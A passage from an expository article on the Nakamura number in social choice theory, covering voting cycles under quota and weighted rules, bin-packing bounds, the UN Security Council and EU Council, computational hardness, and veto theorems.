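| 1 | x₃, x₂, x₁, x₀ | x₄, x₃, x₂, x₁, x₀ |
| 2 | x₀, x₃, x₂, x₁ | x₀, x₄, x₃, x₂, x₁ |
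| 3 | x₁, x₀, x₃, x₂ | x₁, x₃, x₀, x₂, x₄ |
| 4 | x₂, x₁, x₀, x₃ | x₂, x₁, x₀, x₄, x₃ |

With four alternatives, each one loses to the next by three votes to one, and the other two pairs (x₀ and x₂, x₁ and x₃) tie at two votes each.

Adding the whole committee to the list of coalitions would lengthen this cycle, but it would also create a shortcut, as it did with five voters. Muto shows how to avoid that when the Nakamura number is at least four, using an idea he credits to John Ferejohn and Richard McKelvey. The right-hand column shows an example. Voters 1, 2 and 4 place x₄ directly above x₃, while voter 3 puts x₄ last and moves x₃ above x₀. All five comparisons in the cycle are now three to one, and the other five pairs are tied. The committee has a cycle of five alternatives with no shorter cycle inside it, even though its Nakamura number is four.

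## Simple majority and supermajority quotas

Under a quota rule, any q of the n voters form a winning coalition. It makes no difference who they are, so the Nakamura number depends only on n and q:

ν = ⌈n / (n − q)⌉.

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The denominator, n − q, is the number of votes a proposal can lose and still pass. In the committee of five, quotas of two, three and four votes give denominators of three, two and one. The fractions 5/3, 5/2 and 5/1 round up to two, three and five, which match the earlier values. Under unanimity the denominator is zero, and the number is treated as infinite.

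### Counting the votes in a cycle

Suppose that m alternatives form a cycle, and call each of its m dominations a link. Every link needs at least q supporters, so the whole cycle needs at least mq supporting votes. A voter with acyclic preferences can support at most m − 1 of the links, so n voters can supply at most (m − 1)n votes. A cycle is therefore possible only if

mq ≤ (m − 1)n.

Rearranging gives m(n − q) ≥ n, so m must be at least n/(n − q), rounded up to a whole number. This limit still holds if a voter is indifferent between some alternatives, because that voter supports fewer links.

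In Condorcet's example with sixty voters, majorities preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Fifty voters ranked the candidates A, B, C or B, C, A or C, A, B, and each of them supported two of these three preferences. The other ten supported only one. That makes 110 supporting votes, which is the sum of the three majorities, 42, 35 and 33. Sixty voters can supply at most 120 votes to a cycle of three, so at least one of the majorities in such a cycle must be 40 or smaller.

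If a board of nine requires seven votes, a cycle of four alternatives is impossible, because it would need 28 supporting votes and the members can supply only 27. A cycle of five is possible, since it needs 35 and they can supply 36.

In *Bounds for the Nakamura number*, Freixas and Kurz (2017) prove the same limit without mentioning preferences, and their proof also covers voters with unequal weights. They take the winning coalitions one at a time and track the voters who belong to all of them so far. Each coalition leaves out at most n − q voters, so at least n − r(n − q) voters belong to all of the first r coalitions. These coalitions can have no voter in common only if r(n − q) is at least n, which is the inequality above with r in place of m.

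### Dividing the voters into blocks

A cycle of this length always exists when n − q is at least one. The voters can be divided into m blocks of at most n − q voters each exactly when m(n − q) ≥ n. The blocks are assigned successive rotations of a single ranking, as in the construction from winning coalitions, so that each block opposes a different link. At most n − q voters therefore oppose any link, and at least q support it.

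For the board of nine that requires seven votes, n − q is two, so five blocks are enough.

| Members | Ranking | Link they oppose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | a, b, c, d, e | e over a |
| 3 and 4 | b, c, d, e, a | a over b |
| 5 and 6 | c, d, e, a, b | b over c |
| 7 and 8 | d, e, a, b, c | c over d |
| 9 | e, a, b, c, d | d over e |

Here d beats e by eight votes to one, and the other four links pass by seven to two. With only four blocks, one would have at least three members, and the link they opposed would get at most six votes.

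Freixas and Kurz credit the quota formula to Ferejohn and Grether's *On a class of rational social decision procedures* (1974) and Peleg's *Consistent Voting Systems* (1978), both published before Nakamura's theorem. Peleg studied strategic voting and constructed rules that treat all voters alike and under which some strong equilibrium always gives the same outcome as honest voting. In a strong equilibrium, no group of voters can all gain by changing their votes together. If a coalition could replace the honest outcome with one all its members preferred, no strong equilibrium could produce the honest outcome. The honest outcome must therefore be in the core, so the number of alternatives matters in his problem too. *Judgment aggregation by quota rules* cites an earlier article, J. Craven's *Majority Voting and Social Choice* (1971).

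### What different quotas achieve

The table lists the number of votes needed under some common requirements, and the resulting Nakamura numbers, for a board of nine and an assembly of 100.

| Requirement | Votes out of 9 | Nakamura number | Votes out of 100 | Nakamura number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 5 | 3 | 51 | 3 |
| At least two thirds | 6 | 3 | 67 | 4 |
| More than two thirds | 7 | 5 | 67 | 4 |
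| At least three quarters | 7 | 5 | 75 | 4 |
| At least 90% | 9 | infinite | 90 | 10 |
| All but one | 8 | 9 | 99 | 100 |

Nakamura's theorem guarantees an undominated alternative among three when an assembly of 100 requires 75 votes, and among nine when it requires 90.

Rounding a percentage up to a whole number of votes can change the Nakamura number. A two-thirds rule requires exactly six votes on a board of nine, so three equal blocks can produce a cycle. An assembly of 100 needs 67 votes, slightly more than two thirds, which is enough to prevent cycles of three. An assembly of 99 would need only 66 votes and would have a Nakamura number of three. For the board of nine, 90% comes to 8.1 votes, so all nine members must agree and each has a veto. If a tenth member joined, nine votes would be enough and the Nakamura number would drop from infinity to ten.

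The other kind comes from rounding n/(n − q). In the assembly of 100, every quota from 51 to 66 gives a Nakamura number of three, so raising the quota from 51 to 66 rules out some cycles but doesn't extend the guarantee. Three alternatives can still form a cycle at a quota of 66. If 34 members rank the alternatives a, b, c, another 33 rank them b, c, a and the last 33 rank them c, a, b, then a beats b and b beats c with 67 votes each, and c beats a with 66. Raising the quota to 67 extends the guarantee by one alternative.

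Near unanimity, adding one vote to the quota makes a much larger difference. In the assembly, a quota of 98 gives a Nakamura number of 50, a quota of 99 gives 100, and a quota of 100 gives infinity. Some values never occur. The assembly's number is 10 at quotas of 89 and 90 and 12 at 91, so it is never 11. The number for the board of nine rises from three at a quota of six to five at a quota of seven, so it is never four. The board therefore needs a quota of at least seven to rule out cycles among three alternatives, and that quota also rules them out among four.

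For a group to be guaranteed an undominated alternative when choosing among k, the Nakamura number must be greater than k, which happens exactly when the quota q is more than (k − 1)/k of the voters. The quota must be more than two thirds for three alternatives, more than three quarters for four, and more than nine tenths for ten. In 1979 Joseph Greenberg published a related threshold for alternatives that are points in a policy space. That threshold depends on the number of dimensions rather than the number of alternatives.

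Condorcet suggested requiring a lead of one third of the votes, or two thirds against one third. This is nearly right for three candidates. Three equal groups of voters can still produce a cycle with leads of exactly that size, but requiring any larger lead prevents cycles. With four candidates the requirement is too weak, because four equal groups can produce a cycle in which every winner has three quarters of the votes, a lead of one half.

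### Why four voters are an exception

The Nakamura number of simple majority rule is three for almost every electorate, however large. These are the values for small ones.

| Voters | Majority | Votes it can do without | n/(n − q) | Nakamura number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | – | infinite |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 2.33 | 3 |
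| 8 | 5 | 3 | 2.67 | 3 |

When n is odd and at least three, a majority can do without (n − 1)/2 voters, so the ratio in the fourth column is 2 + 2/(n − 1), which is at most three. When n is even, a majority needs one vote more than half, so it can do without only n/2 − 1 voters. With two voters, each therefore has a veto. For larger even n, the ratio is 2 + 4/(n − 2), which is four for four voters, three for six, and closer to two for larger electorates.

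With four voters, a majority is three votes, or three quarters of the electorate, which is a higher share than in any larger group. Each block in the construction can therefore have only one voter, so three blocks cannot include everyone. Four alternatives allow four blocks, which is enough. The result is the same cycle as in the earlier four-member committee that required three votes, with the alternatives renamed. Voters 1 to 4 have the rankings a, b, c, d; b, c, d, a; c, d, a, b; and d, a, b, c, so a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a.

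If d is withdrawn, voters 1 and 4 rank the remaining alternatives a, b, c, while voter 2 ranks them b, c, a and voter 3 ranks them c, a, b. Alternative a still beats b, and b still beats c, but c and a tie with two votes each. Nothing dominates a, so the core is {a}. Withdrawing any other alternative instead would have the same effect.

This advantage depends on leaving ties unresolved. If voter 3 had a casting vote, c would beat a and the three remaining alternatives would form a cycle. Voter 3 could then win with either voter 1 or voter 2, and voters 1, 2 and 4 could win together. These three coalitions have no member in common, so the Nakamura number would fall to three.

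### The same exception in group manipulation

The four-voter exception also appears in a recent impossibility result about strategic voting. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026), in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, study groups whose members know one another's preferences but not how anyone else will vote. Such a group can compare the outcomes possible if its members vote honestly with those possible if they submit a different set of rankings, called a false report. A false report is an obvious manipulation if honest voting could lead to an outcome that every member considers worse than any the false report could produce. It is also obvious if the false report could lead to an outcome that every member considers better than any honest voting could produce.

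Their theorem covers every voting rule that elects an alternative whenever more than half of the voters rank it first. This includes all rules that elect a Condorcet winner when there is one. With at least three voters and at least three alternatives, every such rule allows obvious manipulation by some group, except possibly when there are exactly four voters and three alternatives.

The proof uses a majority cycle, and Arribillaga and colleagues note its relation to Nakamura's argument for an empty core. Suppose the voters form three blocks with the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, with any other alternatives ranked below these. If the rule elects a, the second and third blocks both prefer c. If together they contain more than half of the voters, they can guarantee c by all ranking it first, however the first block votes. When they report honestly, a can still win, but the false report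 guarantees c, so the manipulation is obvious. If the rule elects b or c instead, another pair of blocks can do the same. If it elects something outside the cycle, everyone prefers a, and any two blocks that form a majority can guarantee it.

The argument requires any two of the three blocks to form a majority, so each block must contain fewer than half of the voters. This is possible for every electorate of three or more voters except four. With four voters, one block must have two members, and the other two blocks together have only two votes, which is not a majority. A fourth alternative makes a cycle possible. In the four-voter cycle above, whichever alternative the rule elects, three voters prefer the same replacement.

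With only three alternatives, Nakamura's theorem guarantees the four voters a nonempty core, so this proof cannot work. Arribillaga and colleagues find a family of rules that are safe from obvious manipulation, which the proof's failure alone does not show. These rules give an alternative one point for each first place, t points for each second place and none for a third. With four voters and three alternatives, no group has an obvious manipulation if t is at least 1/2 and less than 2/3. If t is below 1/2, two voters who agree on the worst alternative can sometimes keep it from winning by ranking the same alternative first. If t is at least 2/3 but below one, three voters with the same ranking can keep their second choice from winning by having one of them rank it last.

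The Borda count is the case where t is 1/2. In this small electorate it also always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, though it does not in general. If a voter's first, second and third choices get two, one and zero points, an alternative's score equals the total number of votes it gets in its two pairwise contests. A Condorcet winner gets at least three of the four votes in each contest, so it scores at least six. Any other alternative gets at most one vote against the Condorcet winner and four against the third alternative, so it scores at most five.

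Under any rule covered by the theorem, a group of fewer than half of the voters can never manipulate obviously, because the remaining voters can elect any alternative by all ranking it first. Outside the exceptional case, some bare majority can, so when the number of voters is odd, a bare majority is the smallest group with an obvious manipulation.

### When everyone but one person agrees

The highest quota that gives nobody a veto is n − 1, and its Nakamura number is n. Cycles are therefore possible when there are at least as many alternatives as voters, even though all voters but one prefer each alternative in the cycle to the next.

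Such cycles are easy to produce when people are dividing something. Suppose five partners have ten coins, can change the division if four of them agree, and care only about their own shares. They start with shares of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 coins. A proposal to take all four coins from the last partner and give one to each of the others passes four to one. Now the fourth partner has four coins, and a proposal to redistribute her coins in the same way also passes. After five such votes, the partners are back at the original division.

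Sakamoto (2024), in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, argues that cycles under supermajority voting may be more serious than people usually expect, because when the alternatives are economic allocations, the preferences needed for a cycle can follow from the allocations themselves. Treating all patterns of preference as equally likely would therefore be misleading. The partners' cycle supports his point for decisions about who gets what. It is less relevant to a choice such as where to build a library, where one person's gain need not be another's loss.

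Sakamoto's main result concerns the Pareto principle, which holds that one state of affairs is better than another if everyone prefers it. The principle is hard to apply when the two states contain different people, since someone who exists in only one of them may have no preference. He therefore considers an extension under which the first state is better if all but one of n possible people prefer it and the remaining person does not prefer the second. He proves that this extension, too, leads to cycles. For three people, his construction gives the following levels of well-being.

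| State | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | does not exist |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | does not exist | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | does not exist | 4 | 2 |

Persons 1 and 2 are better off in state 1 than in state 2, and better off in state 2 than in state 3. Person 3 does not exist in state 2, so she has no preference in either comparison. The extended principle therefore ranks state 1 above state 2 and state 2 above state 3. In the same way, it ranks state 3 above state 4, state 4 above state 5, state 5 above state 6, and state 6 above state 1.

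The philosopher Larry Temkin described a shorter cycle of this kind in 1987, with three possible people and three states. In each of his comparisons, however, only one person prefers the better state, and the other two people cannot compare the states. In Sakamoto's version, with any number of people greater than one, all but one prefer the better state.

His cycle has 2n states, twice as many as a voting cycle needs when the quota is n − 1. In a voting cycle, each voter can oppose one link and support all the others. The extended principle allows nobody to oppose a link, so each person must instead be absent from at least one state, which removes their support from the two links next to it. Each link can lack the support of at most one person, so n people require at least 2n links.

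If nonexistence counts as a well-being of zero, person 3 prefers state 3 to state 2, and the extended principle no longer ranks those two states. The six states still form a cycle under a voting rule that requires two votes out of three, because the other two people prefer state 2. Sakamoto notes in a footnote that rotated rankings of n alternatives are enough to produce a cycle under a voting rule, without this longer construction.

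He considers saving the principle by assigning a fixed value to nonexistence, but argues that this leads to other unwelcome conclusions. If the value is very low, a huge population whose lives are only slightly above it can count as better than a smaller, happy one. Without a fixed value, avoiding the cycle means letting one person's nonexistence block a ranking that everyone else supports, which he describes as a kind of veto. The same difficulty arises when everyone exists but some people cannot compare certain options, such as a career as a scholar and one as an artist.

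## Weighted votes and the problem of computing the number

The quota formula assumes that every voter has one vote. In a shareholders' meeting, some people have many more votes than others, so the number of votes a proposal can lose doesn't determine how many people it can lose. Suppose six business partners have 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 votes, fifteen in all, and a decision needs ten. A coalition wins if the partners outside it have at most five votes. It can leave out either the partner with four votes and the partner with one, or the three partners with two, two and one.

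Winning coalitions have no member in common exactly when each voter is outside at least one of them. Finding the Nakamura number is therefore a bin-packing problem. Each voter is an item whose size is that voter's number of votes, and each bin's capacity is the total number of votes minus the quota. Each bin holds the voters outside one winning coalition, except that a voter outside several coalitions can go in any one of the corresponding bins. The Nakamura number is the smallest number of bins that can hold all the voters.

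With a quota of ten, the partners fit into three bins of five votes, as 4 + 1, 3 + 2 and 3 + 2. Two bins would hold only ten of the fifteen votes, so the Nakamura number is three. With a quota of eleven, each bin holds four votes and the partners need four bins, as 4, 3 + 1, 3 and 2 + 2, so the number is four. With a quota of twelve, each bin holds three votes, and the partner with four votes does not fit. That partner has a veto, so the number is infinite.

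The bins also give a cyclic profile, because they can replace the blocks of voters in the previous section. With a quota of ten, every link in the partners' cycle passes by ten votes to five.

Freixas and Kurz connect the Nakamura number to the cutting-stock problem, in which a manufacturer cuts pieces of given lengths from rods of a fixed length with as little waste as possible. The voters correspond to the pieces, and the total weight minus the quota corresponds to the length of a rod.

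### Upper and lower bounds

Let w be the total number of votes, q the quota and h the largest number of votes that any one voter has, all of them whole numbers. If nobody has a veto, Freixas and Kurz prove that

⌈w / (w − q)⌉ ≤ ν ≤ ⌈w / (w − q − h + 1)⌉.

The lower bound is the earlier limit for quota rules, counted in votes instead of voters. If r bins hold all the voters, their combined capacity, r(w − q), must be at least w, so r is at least w/(w − q), rounded up to a whole number.

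The upper bound comes from taking the voters in any order and filling one bin at a time, starting a new bin whenever the next voter does not fit. That voter has at most h votes, so the current bin already contains at least w − q − h + 1 votes. Every bin except the last contains at least this many, which limits the number of bins.

When everyone has one vote, h is one and both bounds equal the quota formula. The bounds also stay close to each other when no voter has enough votes to fill much of a bin. If shareholders have 1,000 votes in total, the quota is 750 and nobody has more than ten votes, the Nakamura number is either four or five. For the six partners with a quota of ten, the bounds are three and eight, and the upper bound is useless because six bins are always enough for six voters without a veto.

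Packing the heaviest voters first often gives a better upper bound, but not always the exact number. In one of Freixas and Kurz's examples, ten voters have five votes each, thirty have two votes each, and the quota is 99 out of 110, so each bin has room for eleven votes. Packing the heaviest voters first puts two five-vote voters in each of the first five bins, with room for one more vote in each. The thirty two-vote voters then fill six more bins, making eleven. But one five-vote voter and three two-vote voters fill a bin exactly, so ten bins are enough. The lower bound is also ten, so no packing uses fewer.

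The lower bound can change when the votes and quota change, even if the same coalitions win. Suppose five voters have nine votes each, five have seven, and the quota is 60 out of 80. Each bin has room for 20 votes, so the lower bound is 80/20, or four. But a bin can hold any two voters and never three, so the Nakamura number is five. Any eight voters win and no seven do, so we could give each voter one vote and set the quota at eight without changing which coalitions win. The lower bound would then be 10/2, or five, which equals the Nakamura number.

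### When the light voters do not fit

In another of Freixas and Kurz's examples, ten voters have nine votes each, four have two votes each, and two have one vote each. The total is 100 and the quota is 90, so each bin has room for ten votes and the lower bound is ten.

No two nine-vote members can share a bin, so the ten of them need ten bins. Each bin then has one unit of room left, which is enough for a one-vote member but not a two-vote member.

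| Bins | Voters in each bin | Votes in each bin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | one with nine votes, one with one | 10 |
| 3 to 10 | one with nine votes | 9 |
| 11 | four with two votes | 8 |

Bins 3 to 10 have eight units of room left in total, as many as the four two-vote members need, but each bin has only one unit, so none of these members fits. All four fit into an eleventh bin, so the Nakamura number is eleven.

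The votes in this example are already as small as whole numbers allow, and every winning coalition that cannot spare a member has exactly 90 votes, but these properties do not make the lower bound exact. The bound becomes exact if the three kinds of voters instead have thirteen, three and one votes and the quota is 130. The same coalitions win, but the total is now 144 and each bin has room for fourteen votes, so the lower bound is 144/14, which rounds up to eleven.

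Adding small voters can also remove the gap. Freixas and Kurz prove that the lower bound becomes exact if enough one-vote members join while the quota remains the same share of the total. In this example, 110 new members are enough. The total is then 210, the quota, still 90%, is 189, and each bin has room for 21 votes. Each of ten bins can hold one nine-vote member and twelve votes from the others, with the one-vote members filling any remaining space, so the Nakamura number falls from eleven to ten. By the same theorem, replacing each voter with enough copies, each with the original number of votes, also makes the bound exact.

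For some rules, the bound is not exact however the votes are distributed among the voters. Freixas and Kurz take an example from a difficult cutting-stock problem. Eleven voters have 9, 12, 12, 16, 16, 46, 46, 54, 69, 77 and 102 votes, and the quota is 304 out of 459. Each bin has room for 155 votes (459 − 304), so the lower bound is three.

Three bins would have only six units of spare room in total, so each would need to contain at least 149 votes. The voter with 102 votes would have to share a bin with others whose votes total between 47 and 53. The only such groups are 9, 12, 16 and 16, or 9, 12, 12 and 16. In either case, no combination of the remaining voters brings the voter with 77 to a total between 149 and 155. Four bins are enough: 102 + 46, 77 + 69 + 9, 54 + 46 + 16 + 16 + 12, and the last 12 alone.

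The bound fails here because it cannot exceed the number of bins needed when fractions of bins are allowed, such as half a bin packed one way and half packed another. With fractions allowed, three bins are enough in this example. Freixas and Kurz conjectured that the Nakamura number of any weighted rule is at most one more than this fractional number of bins, rounded down.

### The UN Security Council

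The United Nations' *Voting system* gives two voting rules for the fifteen-member Security Council. Procedural decisions need any nine votes. Other decisions need nine votes, including those of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every winning coalition on these other decisions therefore includes all five, so the Nakamura number is infinite.

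For procedural decisions, by contrast, up to six members can be left out. Since 15/6 rounds up to three, three alternatives can form a cycle.

A country that is party to a dispute must abstain from some decisions about it, but the number remains infinite as long as one permanent member is not a party. Permanent members may also abstain voluntarily, which does not block a decision. In 2020 the Council adopted resolution 2504 with only one permanent member voting in favor and the other four abstaining, according to *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement will sit on the Security Council in 2022*. The infinite number therefore applies to a Council whose permanent members vote on every comparison, not one in which they abstain from some.

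### The Council of the European Union

The Council of the European Union makes most of its decisions by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the Union's population. With 27 members, that means at least fifteen states. A blocking minority must include at least four states, so any 24 states can pass a decision whatever their population.

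Any two winning coalitions share a state, because each contains at least fifteen of the 27, so the Nakamura number is at least three. Three winning coalitions with no common member exist if the states can be divided into three groups, each with at most twelve states and at most 35% of the population. This is a packing problem in which each bin has two limits, one on the number of states and one on population.

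The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) gives the population figures for 2026. The total is 452,162,974 and the threshold is 293,905,933, so the states outside a winning coalition can have at most 158,257,041 people. This division meets both limits.

| Group | Members | States | Population | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Germany, Spain, Ireland, Croatia, Lithuania, Slovenia, Latvia, Estonia, Cyprus | 9 | 151,145,514 | 33.43% |
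| 2 | France, Italy, Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, Slovakia, Luxembourg, Malta | 8 | 153,031,846 | 33.84% |
| 3 | Poland, Romania, Netherlands, Belgium, Czechia, Portugal, Sweden, Greece, Hungary, Austria | 10 | 147,985,614 | 32.73% |

Any two of these groups can pass a decision without the third. Groups 2 and 3 have 18 states and 66.57% of the population, groups 1 and 3 have 19 states and 66.16%, and groups 1 and 2 have 17 states and 67.27%. No state belongs to all three coalitions, so the Nakamura number is three, the same as for simple majority rule in most electorates.

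If the three groups' rankings of three policies are rotations of one another, each policy loses to another by a qualified majority. There is no particular reason to expect these countries to divide this way. The calculation shows only that the two thresholds do not prevent a cycle among three policies.

Raising the population threshold to 67% would make this division impossible, because three groups with at most 33% each could not contain everyone. A cycle would still be possible, however, because the rule on blocking minorities would let the other 24 states outvote Germany, France and Italy, which have almost 47% of the population. Those 24 can be divided into two groups of twelve, with about 26% and 27% of the population. One of them could consist of group 1 without Germany, plus Romania, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg.

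### An integer program

The EU rule has no single list of votes and one quota, so the bounds for weighted rules do not apply to it directly. Freixas and Kurz give a method that works for any simple game. It is an integer program, meaning an optimization problem whose variables must be whole numbers. For each winning coalition S, the variable x_S is one if S is in the chosen collection and zero if it is not. The program is to minimize r subject to three conditions:

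- Σ x_S = r, where the sum runs over all winning coalitions;
- Σ x_S ≤ r − 1 for each voter i, where the sum runs over the winning coalitions that contain i;
- x_S is 0 or 1 for every winning coalition S.

The first condition makes r the number of chosen coalitions. The second ensures that each voter is missing from at least one of them, so the smallest possible r is the Nakamura number. If there is a veto player, that player belongs to all r coalitions and the second condition cannot be met, so the program has no solution and the Nakamura number is infinite.

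The program needs variables only for the *minimal* winning coalitions, those that would lose if any member left. Even so, if 27 members with one vote each decide by simple majority, there are 20,058,300 such coalitions.

When many voters are interchangeable, it is enough to count how many of each kind a coalition leaves out. Freixas and Kurz use this to write a smaller program. In their example with a quota of 90, the 21 minimal winning coalitions are of only two types. One consists of all ten nine-vote members, and so leaves out the four two-vote members and both one-vote members. The other leaves out one nine-vote member and one one-vote member. If the collection has x coalitions of the first type and y of the second, the program is to minimize x + y subject to

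y ≥ 10, 4x ≥ 4 and 2x + y ≥ 2.

These conditions ensure that the coalitions leave out every nine-vote, two-vote and one-vote member respectively. The solution is x = 1 and y = 10, which again gives eleven.

### Why the number is hard to compute

Integer programs can take a very long time to solve, and the underlying problem is itself hard. Freixas and Kurz show that even deciding whether a weighted rule has a Nakamura number of two is *NP-hard*. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem can be solved this fast.

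The proof uses the partition problem, a standard NP-hard problem that asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. Each number on the list becomes one voter's votes, and a coalition wins if it holds at least half the total. Two winning coalitions can have no voter in common only if each holds exactly half the votes, so the Nakamura number is two if and only if the list can be split evenly. A fast way to recognize a Nakamura number of two would therefore also solve the partition problem quickly.

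For example, voters with 8, 6, 4 and 2 votes fit into two bins of ten, as 8 + 2 and 6 + 4. Voters with 8, 5, 4 and 3 votes also have twenty in total, but no group of them has exactly ten, so they need three bins.

A quota of exactly half is unusual, but a two-thirds quota causes the same difficulty. If a new voter has half as many votes as everyone else combined, and the quota is two thirds of the new total, the new voter fills one bin exactly. The others fit into two more bins only if their votes can be split evenly. Deciding whether the number is three is therefore NP-hard as well, even though any two winning coalitions share a voter under this rule.

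Bartholdi, Narasimhan and Tovey (1991), in *Recognizing majority-rule equilibrium in spatial voting games*, had already proved that finding the Nakamura number of a weighted rule is NP-hard. They studied elections in which the alternatives are points in a policy space and voters prefer points closer to their own ideal. A large enough Nakamura number guarantees an undominated point, but their result means that even this sufficient condition is hard to check. They also proved that it is hard to tell whether a given point can be defeated, and suggested that a policy might survive in practice because nobody can find an alternative that beats it.

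Takamiya and Tanaka (2016), in *Computational complexity in the design of voting rules*, study how hard it is for the designer of a voting rule to determine whether the core will always be nonempty. The input is a list of winning coalitions and a finite set of alternatives. By Nakamura's theorem, the core is empty at some profile exactly when some collection of winning coalitions has no common member and contains no more coalitions than there are alternatives. Takamiya and Tanaka prove that deciding whether such a collection exists is NP-complete.

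Takamiya and Tanaka show that computing the number remains hard even when the designer has a complete list of winning coalitions. This does not follow from the results on weighted rules, where the input is only a quota and one number for each voter. A list of the winning coalitions can be exponentially longer, so a method that is slow relative to the length of the weighted description might be fast relative to the length of the list.

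The proof starts from the minimum cover problem, which asks whether r sets from a given collection can cover every item. This problem is NP-complete even if no set has more than three items. Each item becomes a voter, and each set becomes the group that one winning coalition leaves out. The proof then adds a voter who belongs to all of these coalitions and a winning coalition that leaves out only that voter. A collection of winning coalitions with no common member must include this last coalition and enough others that each remaining voter is left out of at least one. The Nakamura number is therefore one more than the smallest number of sets that cover all the items. With r + 1 alternatives, the core can be empty exactly when r sets are enough.

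The problem is thus hard even if every winning coalition leaves out at most three people. If every coalition leaves out at most two, there is a fast method. The problem also remains hard if every coalition must contain a fixed share of the voters, even 99%. To prove this, Takamiya and Tanaka add a large number of voters to all the original coalitions, and for each new voter they add a coalition that leaves out only that person. Every coalition is then large, and the Nakamura number rises by exactly the number of new voters, so adding the same number of alternatives leaves the answer unchanged.

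Takamiya and Tanaka conclude that designers may be unable to check some rules in practice. This conclusion concerns the worst cases as the input grows, and not every rule is difficult to check. The EU calculation took only three groups and some addition. The partition problem is also manageable when the numbers of votes are small, because a computer can add the voters one at a time and keep a list of the totals that some group can reach.

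A collection of coalitions with no common member, such as the three groups of EU states, is a short, easily checked proof that the core can be empty. Nobody knows of an equally short proof that works for every rule whose core is always nonempty. For some rules, a veto player or a lower bound larger than the number of alternatives is enough. But in the example with a quota of 304 and three alternatives, the lower bound is only three, and showing that the core is never empty meant ruling out every way of packing eleven voters into three bins.

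## What a rule must give up to handle more alternatives

The exact Nakamura number of a complicated rule can be hard to find, but a few simple facts about the rule limit its size. For rules without a veto player, the earlier upper limits were s + 1, where s is the size of the smallest winning coalition, and n, the number of voters. Freixas and Kurz prove a more general limit that includes both. If k winning coalitions have c members in common, the Nakamura number is at most k + c, because adding a winning coalition that excludes the first common member, another that excludes the second, and so on gives a collection with no common member.

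On the board of nine that requires seven votes, one coalition of seven gives a limit of eight. A second coalition that leaves out two other members shares five members with the first, which lowers the limit to seven. A third coalition chosen the same way lowers it to six, and a fourth lowers it to five, which is the true value.

Among monotonic rules for n voters without a veto player, only the rule that requires n − 1 votes reaches the limit of n. If the Nakamura number is n, every winning coalition has at least n − 1 members. Since no voter has a veto, each voter is missing from some winning coalition, which must contain everybody else. Every group of n − 1 voters can therefore win. Freixas and Kurz show that the limit falls to n − d if d of the voters have votes that never matter, meaning that they belong to no minimal winning coalition.

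### The veto theorem

Because the limit is n, only a rule with a veto player can guarantee a choice when there are at least as many alternatives as voters. Muto's statement of Nakamura's theorem includes this result.

Blau and Deb (1977), in *Social Decision Functions and the Veto*, reached almost the same conclusion two years before Nakamura's theorem appeared in print, but they started from conditions on the rule instead of a list of winning coalitions. As Holliday and Pacuit (2020) state the theorem in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, it applies to any rule that turns voters' linear orders into an acyclic group preference and satisfies independence, neutrality and monotonicity. Independence means that only the voters' preferences between x and y affect how the rule compares them. Neutrality means that the rule treats all alternatives alike, and monotonicity means that extra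 support for x never hurts x. If there are at least as many alternatives as voters, such a rule gives some voter a veto over every comparison.

The two results agree because these conditions turn the rule into a simple game. Independence and neutrality make the outcome depend only on which voters prefer x to y, and monotonicity ensures that a winning set of supporters still wins when it grows. If no set of supporters ever wins, everyone has a veto. Holliday and Pacuit add that the proof does not need full acyclicity, only that some alternative always remains undefeated.

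Blau and Deb's theorem also covers groups. If we divide the voters into no more groups than there are alternatives, at least one group has a veto when its members agree. Otherwise the voters outside each group would form a winning coalition, and these coalitions would have no common member. With five alternatives and five groups of twenty voters, at least one group can block any change. If the rule treats voters alike, every group of twenty can, so a proposal needs at least 81 votes out of 100. Holliday and Pacuit write "at least" as many groups as alternatives, which must be a slip, because three voters can always choose between two alternatives by majority though none of them has a veto. *Acyclic choice and group veto* (1985) uses group vetoes to prove impossibility theorems that do not require more alternatives than voters.

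The conclusion that one voter must have a veto depends on neutrality. Suppose that two owners can keep their shop as it is, expand it or sell it. An option normally needs both owners' support to beat another, but owner 1 alone can make keeping beat selling, and owner 2 alone can make keeping beat expanding. Neither owner can therefore veto everything. A cycle is still impossible. Keeping beats only one option in any cycle, so at least one owner would have to support every comparison in it, and that owner's own preferences would be cyclic. The core is therefore never empty, even though there are more alternatives than voters.

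In *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, Blair and Pollak (1982) show how much veto power remains without neutrality. They assume independence and require the group to follow any unanimous preference. When there are more alternatives than voters, some individual can still veto a minimum number of the pairwise decisions, and that minimum depends on the number of voters and alternatives. Each shop owner can veto five of the six possible results.

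A group that uses one rule for any number of candidates faces a stricter limit. Holliday and Pacuit prove that if the result between two candidates can't depend on who else is running, a neutral and monotonic rule that always leaves someone undefeated must give some voter a veto. The veto exists even in elections with few candidates, because the same winning coalitions must still leave someone undefeated when candidates outnumber voters. Five councillors choosing a site could avoid a veto on short lists by raising their quota only for longer ones, but then adding a site could change whether one existing site beats another.

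Blau and Deb show that a veto also works on infinite agendas: if no voter has an endless sequence of ever better alternatives, the group has none either. The veto player must prefer each alternative in the group's sequence to the one before it, so an endless sequence for the group would also be endless for that player. When voters can be indifferent, Blau and Deb find that a hierarchy that includes every voter replaces the single veto.

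### The cost in undecided comparisons

An improper rule always has a Nakamura number of two. If a monotonic rule is both proper and strong and has no veto player, its number is exactly three.

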